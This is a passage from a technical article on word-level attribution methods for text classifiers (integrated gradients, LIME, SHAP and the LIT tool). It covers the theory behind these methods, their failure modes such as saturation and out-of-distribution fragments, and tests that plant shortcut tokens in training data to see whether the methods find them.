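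*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, uses this function to show that gradients violate a condition called sensitivity. If an input and the baseline differ in one feature and the model gives them different outputs, sensitivity requires that feature to get a nonzero score.

Integrated gradients satisfies the condition here. As x goes from a baseline of 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. The score is (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). If "dull" and "waste" are separate inputs that add up to x, each gets a score of 0.5.

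The number of steps affects the score's accuracy. With five steps, at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and the score is 0.8 instead of 1. More steps would bring the score closer to 1 but take longer.

In a real model, nobody knows in advance where the output is flat. PAIR's *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for LIT, warns that a token may have a salience score of zero because it is irrelevant or because of saturation, and that there is no simple way to tell which. Deleting one word at a time doesn't reliably distinguish the two either. In the example, removing "dull" leaves x = 1 and a score of 1, and so does removing "waste". The score falls only when the user removes both, so an edit that changes nothing is weak evidence that a word is irrelevant if other words in the text could have the same effect.

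### Comparing the maps

LIT displays the maps from its methods together, which makes it natural for users to compare them. The table suggests that this comparison is harder than it looks.

| Method | What the model must supply | Scores | Unit | Total score for x in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Gradients | Unsigned | Token | 0 |
| Gradient times input | Gradients and embeddings | Signed | Token | 0 |
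| Integrated gradients | Gradients and embeddings; it must also accept altered embeddings | Signed | Token | 1 |
| LIME | Predictions only | Signed | Word | 1, if x is either fully present or absent |

LIME in LIT splits text at spaces and punctuation, while the gradient methods use the model's own tokenizer, which may break a word into pieces. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", and integrated gradients gives them 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1. Adding these to get 0.4 for the word is reasonable because the scores are shares of a total. But a user glancing at the map sees two pieces that support the label and one that opposes it, beside a single LIME score for the whole word. Gradient norms are harder to combine because they aren't shares of a total. PAIR say that this difference in splitting often makes LIME's word scores "incomparable" with the token scores.

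LIT also colours the methods differently, using shades of purple for gradient norm and a scale from red to green for the signed methods. Green marks positive scores, which support the class that LIT is explaining. If that class is "negative", the words "dull" and "waste" should be green, although they were red on the bookseller's screen and many people would expect red for a complaint.

Two correct maps could differ even with the same units and colours, because the methods compare the text with different things. Gradient norm uses tiny changes to an embedding, integrated gradients uses the whole distance from a baseline, and LIME uses copies of the text with words missing. PAIR advise users to look for patterns that several methods share. This is a sensible way to choose what to test first, but methods can also agree because they share a weakness, as the two plain gradient methods do under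 saturation.

### Testing a map by editing the text

LIT's own examples follow a loop. The user finds a text worth examining, reads its salience map and forms a hypothesis about what the model depends on. She edits the text to test the hypothesis, runs the model again, and checks whether the model behaves the same way across a slice of the dataset.

The salience map may only suggest what to test next. In *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, a post announcing the tool, Wexler and Tenney (2020) show a film review that a sentiment classifier got wrong. The map suggests that "laughable" raised the score for "positive". A practitioner might guess that the classifier confuses the word with praise for a comedy. She could test this by replacing "laughable" and looking up other reviews that use it.

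Tenney and colleagues also used the tool to examine negation. They loaded a standard collection of film-review sentences and a classifier built on BERT, a neural language model. They searched for "not" and found 56 sentences, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly.

That is a good result, but it isn't conclusive. A classifier that got one such sentence in twenty wrong would still have about a 6% chance of getting all 56 right. A classifier that treated "not" as a sign of a bad review might also do well if most of the 56 were negative.

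They then examined a negative example, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The salience maps suggested that "not" and "ultimate" were important, so they edited each in turn. Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive. Replacing "ultimate" with "worst" in the original sentence made it mildly positive.

Both edits support the map, since changing either word changed the label. The second edit also counts against the suspicion about "not", because a classifier that always treated the word as negative would have labelled the new sentence negative. The classifier seems to use "not" to reverse the effect of the word that follows, but confirming that would take one more edit, "It's the worst depression-era gangster movie". As in the "not bad" example, separate word scores could not have shown such a reversal.

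### When the maps disagree

In another case, from PAIR's tutorial on salience maps, the methods give conflicting results about whether an actress's gender makes the classifier more likely to label a review as negative. The review is negative and discusses her performance.

Integrated gradients gave "actress" and "her" positive scores, which would mean the words made the classifier more confident that the review was negative. LIME gave both words small negative scores, which would mean the opposite. Gradient norm also gave them significant weight, but its scores are unsigned, so they could not resolve the disagreement. All three methods gave more weight to other words, such as "hampered".

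PAIR changed "actress" to "actor" and "her" to "his" and ran the classifier again. It still labelled the review negative, with about the same confidence, and the salience scores hardly changed. PAIR concluded that the model was not displaying sexist behaviour on this example.

Changing "actress" to "actor" showed whether gender affected the prediction, but not which map was right, and both may have been. Integrated gradients compares "actress" with a baseline embedding and LIME compares it with a missing word, while the edit compares it with "actor". If "actor" pushes the prediction towards "negative" just as much, "actress" can have a high score even though gender makes no difference. A user who wants to know about gender needs the comparison with "actor", which none of the maps of the original review provides.

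The edit could still have missed something. PAIR changed two words at once, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. If the classifier was already almost certain, "hampered" and the other words might have kept its confidence high whatever the actor's gender, much as "waste" did after "dull" was removed. A practitioner could check this by repeating the swap in a milder review, where the classifier is less sure.

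PAIR also expected a sexist model to switch to the opposite sentiment after the swap. But a model could be biased enough to matter without changing its label on this review, so the nearly unchanged confidence is better evidence against bias than the unchanged label.

### From one pair to a slice

The third case is about coreference, the task of working out which words refer to the same person or thing. PAIR's *Gender Bias in Coreference* uses the sentence "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash" and a copy with "she" instead of "he". In both, the pronoun should refer to the customer, who is the one paying. LIT's side-by-side view shows that the model treats the two sentences differently and readily links "he" to the technician.

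The sentences come from Winogender, a dataset of 120 templates in which researchers vary only the pronoun. The dataset already includes the kind of swap that PAIR made by hand in the film review, so LIT can show whether the technician example is part of a pattern.

Tenney and colleagues selected occupations in which fewer than 25% of workers are women, according to US labour statistics, then looked at sentences where the pronoun refers to the person with that occupation. The model resolved male pronouns correctly 83% of the time and female pronouns 37.5% of the time. PAIR's web tutorial gives 91% and 37% for what appears to be the same subset. It doesn't explain why its figures differ, but the gap between male and female pronouns is large in both sources. The model's overall accuracy, which the tutorial puts at about 63%, doesn't show this gap.

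Because the sentences differ only in the pronoun, the gap can't come from the men's sentences being easier. It is also much stronger evidence than the technician pair, which could have been a quirk of one sentence and would fall outside the slice because 40% of technicians are women. Testing a slice of mostly female occupations would help explain the gap. If the model did better with "she" there, it would be following stereotypes about particular jobs, but if it still did worse, it might be reluctant to connect female pronouns with any occupation.

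The problem in this case appears only when changing the pronoun also changes the model's answer, and the slice shows how often that leads to errors. A salience map was not needed to find it. A map might have highlighted "he" in the technician sentence, but a good coreference model has to use the pronoun, so a high score would not have indicated a problem.

### What an edit can establish

A single edit shows what the model does with one new text, which can disprove a general rule but can't establish one. The edit with "not the worst" disproved the idea that "not" always counts against a film. But the gangster sentence shows only that the classifier handled one negation in front of "worst". It might still fail on "hardly the worst" or when "not" comes six words earlier.

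To support a general claim, the user has to repeat the edit across many texts. Suppose the bookseller hires a practitioner to investigate the "Kindle" problem. She loads the classifier into LIT and finds 200 positive reviews that mention the word. The classifier has labelled 70 of them (35%) negative, compared with 6% of the positive reviews that don't mention it. This difference alone doesn't show that the word causes the errors. Kindle owners may complain about the formatting even when they love the book, and the classifier may be reacting to those complaints.

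She therefore uses the word replacer to change "Kindle" to "paperback" in all 200 reviews. If the number of errors falls from 70 to 15, the word itself probably caused most of them. If it stays near 70, she should look at what else Kindle owners write. "Paperback" may have its own effect, so she should also try "hardback".

What a user can conclude also depends on how she chooses her edits. HotFlip searches for replacements that change the prediction, so a successful replacement shows that the model has a weakness but not how often ordinary readers' reviews would trigger it. Edits can also produce texts unlike any the model will receive in use. Tenney and colleagues' gangster sentences remain good English after each change, which makes them more informative than sentences with a word missing.

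### The developers' cautions and LIT's intended users

In their tutorial, PAIR call salience methods imperfect and mention research showing that factors that do not affect the prediction can change the salience scores. They also warn that people tend to trust the scores too much, or to misuse methods they think they understand. PAIR recommend treating a salience map as "an entry point for developing hypotheses", which the user should then test on groups of examples and with counterfactual edits.

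Another example in the same tutorial shows how tempting it is to stop at the salience map. PAIR changed "a sometimes tedious film" to "a often tedious film" and found that LIME's score for the changed word switched from positive to negative, while the predicted label stayed the same. PAIR says this makes sense because "often" strengthens the word after it. That may be right, but if the sign had stayed the same, a reader could have said that made sense too, since both phrases are complaints. Being able to think of a reason for the scores shows that they are plausible, not that they are faithful to the model's reasoning, and Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about confusing the two applies to experts as well.

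The maps, edits and slices are meant for people who can act on what they find. LIT's home page, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool*, says the tool is for "researchers and practitioners". PAIR suggests, for example, using it to investigate a failure in a live product, such as wrong results for a search query, and then changing the model or its training data.

The 2020 paper's evidence that LIT is useful consists of three case studies by the tool's own developers. One examined negation, another gender, and the third a news summary containing the garbled phrase "was replaces as captain by former captain". LIT retrieved 25 similar training examples, in which "captain" appeared 34 times and "former" 16 times, so the model may have picked up the phrasing there. The case studies show what skilled users can do with LIT, but the developers didn't compare those users with people who lack the tool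 or record how often a hypothesis formed in LIT turns out to be wrong.

In July 2022, Wexler used PAIR's mailing list *lit-annoucements* to ask for participants in a user study that PAIR was planning. He addressed the request to people who already used LIT and presented it as part of improving the tool. The 2020 paper does not test whether LIT helps an end user, such as the bookseller's employee, decide which predictions to accept.

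## What mathematical analysis shows about word scores

The LIT case studies could not show whether the word scores were faithful, because nobody knew what the models' predictions depended on. Mathematical analysis avoids this problem by starting from models with known formulas. LIME does well on simple models. Shapley values and integrated gradients have attractive mathematical properties, but a theorem shows that their scores can fail for questions people often use them to answer.

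### What LIME's scores converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau studied what scores LIME would give with an unlimited number of altered copies. They analysed the default software as of October 2020, except that they ignored the ridge penalty and gave every word a score. They assumed that the classifier's output is bounded, as a probability is, and that its input is the text's TF-IDF values. A word's TF-IDF value is its count in the text multiplied by a measure of how rare it is in the whole collection. The values are then scaled so that their squares add up to 1.

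As the number of copies grows, the scores settle on fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the text and LIME's settings. If the kernel is wide, so that all copies count about equally, and the text has many distinct words, the limit for word j is roughly

βⱼ ≈ 3 · ( E[f | j] − average over all words k of E[f | k] )

where E[f | j] is the classifier's average output on copies that still contain word j. A word scores highly if the copies that keep it get a higher output than the copies that keep a typical word.

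Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "dull" and 0 otherwise. Copies with "dull" have an average output of 1. About two thirds of the copies that contain "flight" also contain "dull". The share is more than half because a copy that still has "flight" has probably lost fewer words than most. "Dull" therefore scores 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1, and "flight" scores 3 × (2/3 − 2/3) = 0. These scores are correct, and for a rule about one word they are exact at any kernel width.

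If the rule requires both "dull" and "waste", each scores about 0.5, and if it requires three words, each scores about 0.3. The other words get small nonzero scores, which the formulas put at about −0.002 each for the two-word rule in a review with 22 distinct words. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove that LIME gives a score of zero to words a text classifier ignores, although Garreau had helped prove the equivalent for tables of numbers.

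Mardaoui and Garreau's main example is a rule that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a review with all three words, LIME with a wide kernel gives a score of about 0.7 to "food" and 0.2 to each of the others. Deleting any one word would not change the rule's output, as in the saturation example. LIME detects all three words because most of its copies of the review are missing several words, which is an advantage of its broad neighbourhood. When Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on a restaurant review with the default settings, the scores closely matched their predictions.

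They also considered a linear model, which multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by a coefficient and adds up the results. Here the limit is approximately

βⱼ ≈ 1.36 · λⱼ · φⱼ

where λⱼ is the word's coefficient and φⱼ is its TF-IDF value in the text. If "dull" has a coefficient of 0.8 and a value of 0.3, it scores about 0.33. The factor exceeds 1 because deleting other words raises the scaled values of those that remain. It is the same for every word, so the ranking is correct. This result assumes a wide kernel and no word with a dominant TF-IDF value, but it also fitted experiments at the default width. At a much narrower width, it overestimated the size of the scores.

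### From simple rules to modern networks

These results show that LIME more or less finds the right explanation when a model is simple enough for that explanation to be obvious. A method that failed this test would be hard to justify using on more complicated models.

Passing this test is weaker evidence about a modern language model. The classifiers in the analysis use TF-IDF, which ignores word order, so they cannot distinguish "good, not dull" from "dull, not good". The general formula would probably still hold for a network that reads words in order, since the regression needs only a bounded output for each copy. But while anyone can work out the formula's averages for the "dull" rule and see that they match it, nobody can do this for a large network. There, the formula shows only that a score compares averages over thousands of incomplete texts. Mardaoui and Garreau leave more complex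 models to future work.

Mathematical analysis also shows that if a model's output is the sum of two simpler models' outputs, each word's LIME score is the sum of its scores for the two simpler models, apart from sampling noise. This helps with some complicated models, such as random forests. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations.

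### Random sampling and the choice of neighbourhood

LIME's scores can change because it draws different copies or because the user chooses a different neighbourhood. Drawing more copies removes only the first source of instability.

Mardaoui and Garreau prove an upper limit on how many copies are needed, but it is too high to be useful in practice. For a review with 22 distinct words at the default width, their formula requires more than 10⁹⁰ copies to have a 95% chance of an error below 0.1. They suspect that far fewer are needed, and their experiments support this. With the default 5,000 copies, the scores for texts of a few dozen distinct words stayed near the predicted values, while with 50 copies they varied wildly.

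A user can measure this variation by running LIME repeatedly on the same text. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), Zhang, Song and colleagues ran it 100 times on each text and recorded the top words. Their classifier separated newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one post, "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" were among the top words in every run. In a second task, separating posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, the top words could differ between runs.

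Zhang and colleagues thought the three stable words made the classifier seem very credible. But Sternlight is a surname and Netcom was an internet provider, so the classifier may have been using shortcuts like the names and headers that Ribeiro and colleagues found. Repeated runs can show that a score is stable without showing that the model's reason is good.

The bookseller's practitioner could report the spread of each score over, for example, 20 runs. If "drags" averages 0.11 but ranges from −0.02 to 0.24, she should not read much into it. Using four times as many copies would roughly halve the spread.

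Generating more copies of the text does not remove the effect of the choice of neighbourhood. The "not bad" example used every possible version of the text, so it had no sampling error, yet the score for "bad" changed sign when the weights changed.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in artificial data with eight numerical features. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and three features determined the label in each region. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. For several points, LIME mostly selected the features that separated the regions, instead of the ones that determined the label nearby. When they reduced the spread of the samples to a tenth for one of these points, LIME recovered the local features. More samples at the original spread would only have confirmed the first answer. (The experiment assumes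 that the forest learned the pattern in the data, which is likely but not certain.)

For text, a small neighbourhood makes the sampling problem worse, so it is not always the best choice. At a width of 0.05, a fifth of the default, a copy that has lost over a quarter of its words gets a weight below 0.03. About three quarters of the copies lose that many words, so the classifier's predictions for them barely affect the word scores. Mardaoui and Garreau's scores seemed more scattered at that width.

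Some explanations barely depend on the width. For the "food" rule, widths of 0.05 and 0.35 gave slightly different scores but ranked the words in the same order. A user can check whether an explanation depends on the width by running LIME at several widths, and can treat any word whose score changes sign as unexplained.

### Scores from broken sentences

If a classifier was trained on complete reviews, its training data probably included nothing like "on waste of", but LIME still uses the classifier's output for that fragment to compute its scores.

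Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, show that networks can behave strangely on such fragments. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word that seems to matter least, as long as the prediction stays the same. One network answered questions about a paragraph of text. For the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it gave the correct answer with a confidence of 0.78. After input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the network gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

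When people saw the reduced versions, their score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 on questions about paragraphs, and their accuracy fell from 76% to 41% on questions about pictures. The networks' accuracy could not fall, because the method keeps only deletions that leave the prediction unchanged. Crowd workers showed little consistent preference between the reduced texts and random selections of the same number of words.

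The word scores were also unstable from one step to the next. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, deleting a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

Feng and colleagues mostly blame the models. In a question about where the Broncos, an American football team, practised, the gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word. Without that word, a person can't tell which team the question is about, but the network still gave the same answer with high confidence. A salience map that left "Broncos" uncoloured would look wrong, but it would accurately reflect how a flawed model behaves.

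Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the problem lies in how people interpret the scores. They accept that if removing a word changes a trained model's output, the removal caused the change. But people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike any in training, the output also depends on the model's random starting values and the developer's technical choices. Hase and colleagues call such scores "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because the scores convey a different kind of information than people expect.

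Their example is a network that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To score a word, the user replaces it with a mask, a placeholder token, and subtracts the new output from the old one. The mask never appeared in the training data for this task, so the network could not learn a sensible output for it. Suppose two such networks differ only in their random starting numbers, and both give "dull" a 0.95 probability of being negative. If one gives the mask 0.2 and the other gives it 0.7, the scores for "dull" are 0.75 and 0.25. The scores differ because the networks give the mask different outputs, not because of anything either network learned about "dull".

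### Masking, infilling and training on fragments

One response is to remove words in a less disruptive way. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing random tokens from the input to BERT and a related network, RoBERTa, and measured the loss of accuracy. They took a smaller loss to mean that the altered texts were more like those the network was trained on. The two best methods were replacing tokens with a mask and blocking the network's attention to them. For RoBERTa on film reviews, deleting tokens, as LIME does by default, reduced accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than blocking attention.

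Infilling replaces the missing words with likely alternatives from a language model and averages the predictions. It was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it seems like the most natural solution. The test may be partly to blame, because accuracy falls both when a strange input confuses the classifier and when the classifier correctly responds to a change in meaning. For example, if infilling turns "the ending is dull" into "the ending is superb", the new sentence is natural and a good classifier should change its label.

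Another response is to train the model on fragments as well as full texts. Hase and colleagues added a second version of every training text, with 50% to 95% of its words removed and the original label kept. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on fragments rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice of removal method made almost no difference. Hase and colleagues recommend the training for any model that will be explained with word scores, though they can't guarantee that it eliminates the influence of the random starting numbers.

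Feng and colleagues also trained networks on fragments, but with the opposite aim. They rewarded uncertainty on the reduced texts, so that a network would no longer confidently answer a question reduced to "did". Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed, and input reduction stopped earlier, leaving an average of 5.0 words instead of 2.3 in questions about paragraphs. That was an improvement, although five words may still be too few for a sensible question.

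Given "on waste of", the first remedy would have a network predict the most likely original label, while the second would have it give a low-confidence prediction. Either could be reasonable, but they would lead to different word scores, and we can't tell from the original reviews which is right. Both also require retraining, which changes the model the user wanted to explain. Neither is available to an end user, or to a practitioner who can access only a finished model's predictions.

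### An impossibility theorem for SHAP and integrated gradients

SHAP and integrated gradients are often considered more reliable than simpler methods because their scores provably satisfy certain conditions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of these conditions do not help with a common use of the scores and can even hinder it.

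The first condition, completeness, is SHAP's local accuracy with the model's average output over a baseline as the starting value:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here φⱼ is the score of feature j, and X is drawn from the baseline, which may be a set of training examples or a single point such as an embedding of zeros. The second condition, linearity, applies when the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature. Each feature's score must then be the same as if its function were the whole model.

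Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who wants to know how the output would behave if one feature changed a little. For example, would a slightly higher income improve an applicant's chance of a loan? The theorem assumes that:

- the feature is continuous, so it can take any value in a range;
- the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about;
- the model belongs to a class flexible enough to follow any chosen pattern inside that range and straight lines outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can.

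Suppose the user has some rule for deciding, from the scores alone, which of two behaviours the model has. Sensitivity is the chance that the rule detects the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance that it doesn't report it when the first is present. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

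Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better combination.

For example, four classifiers might each take one input, a number from 0 to 1 for how harsh a review's wording is. The review being explained has a harshness of 0.5, and the baseline is 0. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the classifier's output at 0.5 minus its output at 0.

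| Classifier | Output at 0 | Output at 0.4 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0.6 | Score | Effect of slightly harsher wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Output rises |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Output falls |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | No change |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | Output rises |

A, B and C have the same score but respond to harsher wording in three different ways. A and D respond identically near 0.5 but have different scores because they differ at the baseline, far from 0.5. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

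A score can have the opposite sign from the model's slope even if we consider only simple models rather than every possible model. Bilodeau and colleagues show this with a family of simple curves, which includes f(x) = ax² − x. Suppose a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the input is 1, and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The score is then 0.36a − 1, while the slope at the input is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens about 31% of the time.

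They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case, both at finding which way to change a feature and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. They tested no text models.

### Which methods the theorem covers

The theorem covers the version of SHAP that most software uses. It also covers integrated gradients if the model is smooth enough for their scores to be complete. It does not cover standard LIME, which Bilodeau and colleagues list among the methods that do not satisfy both conditions. In the "not bad" example, completeness fails because neither surrogate matched the classifier's output for the full text. The theorem also does not cover plain gradients, which can be used reliably to answer questions about small enough changes.

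Methods that the theorem doesn't cover can still fail. In the experiments, LIME and the gradient methods sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but they did no better than the other methods on images. The version of LIME tested added random noise to numbers instead of deleting words, so the results are little evidence of how well LIME works on text.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover Kernel SHAP on text, because it assumes continuous features and Kernel SHAP treats each word as either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to features with more than a few possible values, but presence has only two. A similar problem still arises with words. The Shapley value of "bad" averages its effects with and without "not", so a score of zero could mean that the word has no effect in either case, or that it raises the output by 0.4 in one and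 lowers it by 0.4 in the other. A user therefore can't learn from the score how deleting "bad" from the full text would change the output.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) separately proves that individual scores can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. In this text, the phrase "not bad" might get one score. The paper also describes the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues as purely negative, overlooking their proof that a more direct method works.

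### Querying the model directly

Without using a score, a user can decide exactly what they want to know about the model and run it on inputs chosen to test it. For example, to find out whether slightly harsher wording raises the output of classifier B, the user can run it on inputs of 0.5 and 0.6 and see the output fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for detecting whether changing a feature within a given range affects the output, if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. The user tries random values in the range and reports an effect if any of them changes the output by more than a chosen threshold. Trying more values can bring the chance of missing a real effect as close to zero as the user likes. The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. In their example with ten features, they estimate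 that it would take roughly 20,000 runs to detect a 1% change in output over 90% of the time.

Questions about a few words take far fewer runs of the classifier to answer, because each word is either present or absent. One extra run shows the effect of deleting "Kindle" from a review, and four runs cover every combination of keeping or deleting two words. Replacing "Kindle" with "paperback" in 200 reviews takes 200 extra runs, compared with 5,000 for a single LIME explanation at the default settings. Replacing the word also keeps the sentences intact, so the result doesn't depend on how the classifier treats fragments.

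However, the user has to think of "Kindle" first. In a review with 22 distinct words, the pairs alone number 231, so she may still need LIME's scores to suggest which to try.

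## Tests of whether word scores match what the model used

Scores that suggest which words to test are useful only if they usually point to words the model used. This is hard to check because the reasons for a neural network's prediction are usually unknown. Researchers therefore test the scores by using models simple enough to read, planting a known cue in the training data, deleting the highlighted words, or comparing the scores from different methods.

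### Transparent models

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a sparse logistic regression, which is a linear formula that ignores most words, and on a decision tree. With both types of classifier, anyone can look up which words a prediction used. The data were 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. They trained both classifiers so that no prediction used more than ten words, and set LIME to give ten words per explanation. On average, LIME found over 90% of the words that the classifiers used.

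A simpler method, which repeatedly deleted the most influential word until the label changed, did much worse on the decision trees. Changing one word at a time often has no effect on a tree's output, whereas most of LIME's copies of the text are missing several words.

The 90% figure is recall, the share of the words used by the model that appear in the explanation. It does not account for irrelevant words in the explanation. If a decision tree used four words and LIME listed those four and six others, recall would be 100%, although most of the list would be irrelevant. Recall also does not measure whether the scores have the right size or sign.

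The result may not carry over to transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models. Ribeiro and colleagues' transparent classifiers ignored word order and used at most ten words, so a ten-word list could include every word they used. A transformer's prediction can depend slightly on each of hundreds of tokens, and the effect of each may depend on the others. A transformer may also react to LIME's text fragments in ways that a simple decision tree would not.

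### Planted shortcuts

To test methods on a more complex model, researchers can put a shortcut in the training data and check whether the scores reveal it. Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early version of this test with random forests. They added ten artificial features to the reviews, each twice as common in one class as in the other during training but equally common in both at test time. They looked for pairs of forests with almost the same validation accuracy but test accuracies at least five points apart. A program simulated a user by marking every artificial feature that appeared in an explanation as untrustworthy. It chose the better forest more often with LIME than with the simpler deletion method, but it had the advantage of a list of the artificial features.

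Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested neural networks and the four methods that LIT offers for text classifiers. They used SST2, a set of film-review sentences averaging 20 tokens, IMDB, a set of film reviews about ten times as long, and Toxicity, a set of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. To each they added 20% more texts, made by inserting invented tokens into existing ones and setting the label by one of three rules:

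- **Single token:** "#0" gives the text label 0, and "#1" gives it label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token is present.
- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

Bastings and colleagues trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time, on data containing a planted shortcut. On new texts with the shortcut, these networks scored at least 99.7%. Networks trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing, so the first group must have used the planted tokens. The rest of the text could still have supported the same label as the shortcut, which would make the tokens less necessary. The researchers therefore also tried shortcuts that contradicted the text's original label, and the results were very similar.

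Precision here is the share of the top-scoring tokens that were planted. It is computed from only the top token for the first rule and the top two for the others, so a method that always finds one token of a pair and misses the other gets 0.5. Each cell below gives the precision on SST2, IMDB and Toxicity, in that order.

| Network and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
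| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29, 0.59, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71, 0.99, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.62, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.61, 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.77, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.71, 0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95, 1.00, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.56 |
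| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.76, 0.35, 0.68 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.88 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.87, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.78 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.84, 0.66, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.66 |

(The integrated gradients rows use a baseline of mask tokens for BERT and unknown-word tokens for the LSTM. The LIME rows use 3,000 copies, with unknown-word tokens in place of the missing words.)

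The gradient norm, the simplest of the four methods, was nearly perfect on BERT but missed about half the tokens in the LSTM's two-token shortcuts. LIME almost always found a single planted token in either network but was less reliable when there were two. For BERT on IMDB's token-in-context rule, a user would have had to read the top 97 tokens in LIME's ranking, on average, to find both planted tokens, compared with the top two in the gradient norm's. LIME shows only ten words by default, so users would often see just one of the two tokens.

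For BERT on IMDB, gradient times input ranked the single planted token first in 59% of reviews, yet the token's average rank was 106. Its average rank in the other reviews must therefore have been about 257, which is near the bottom for texts of this length. The most negative scores are at the bottom of a signed ranking, so the method apparently detected that the token mattered but often got its direction wrong. The gradient norm has no sign, which helps it in a test that only measures whether the planted tokens rank highest.

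Settings that few users would think to check also made a large difference to precision. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the numbers in each token's gradient instead of taking the norm, precision on BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. On SST2's token-in-context rule, LIME's precision fell from 0.88 to 0.63 when it deleted words, as its software does by default, instead of replacing them.

All these figures come from a single training run of each network. The planted tokens were also easier to find than most real shortcuts, because they were invented symbols that followed a strict rule, whereas "Kindle" is an ordinary word only loosely associated with complaints.

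In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) gave beer reviews random labels so that the original text would not help predict them. They then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Only these articles were correlated with the label, so a network with over 97% accuracy had to be using them.

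The text experiments tested attention weights, not LIME or SHAP. Some networks use these weights to control how much each word contributes to later computation. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so a map of the weights would have suggested that the network was using the whole review.

They also tested rationale models, which select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. The models selected the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of each review were informative, the models sometimes selected articles from the other half too. So an explanation can include words the classifier did not use, even when it contains every word the classifier received.

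Zhou and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on photographs of birds with planted artefacts, such as watermarks and blurring. SHAP did best, but it gave only 69% of its total score to the regions that contained the artefacts, when it should have given them close to 100%. Those regions covered 40% of the image on average.

The methods often detected the presence of a watermark in a photograph better than its absence, although a network can base its prediction on either. Photographs are a poor guide to how well these methods work on text, but this finding has a clear parallel. The bookseller's classifier might classify a review as positive partly because it doesn't contain "Kindle". A salience map can't colour a missing word, and LIME only removes words, so it can't show the effect of adding one.

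Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on a real model. The bookseller's practitioner would train a similar classifier on data with a planted shortcut, then check that her method finds it. Bastings and colleagues' results suggest using the same type of network as the real model and trying shortcuts of more than one word, since finding a single-token shortcut is weak evidence that the method will find a two-token one.

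### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

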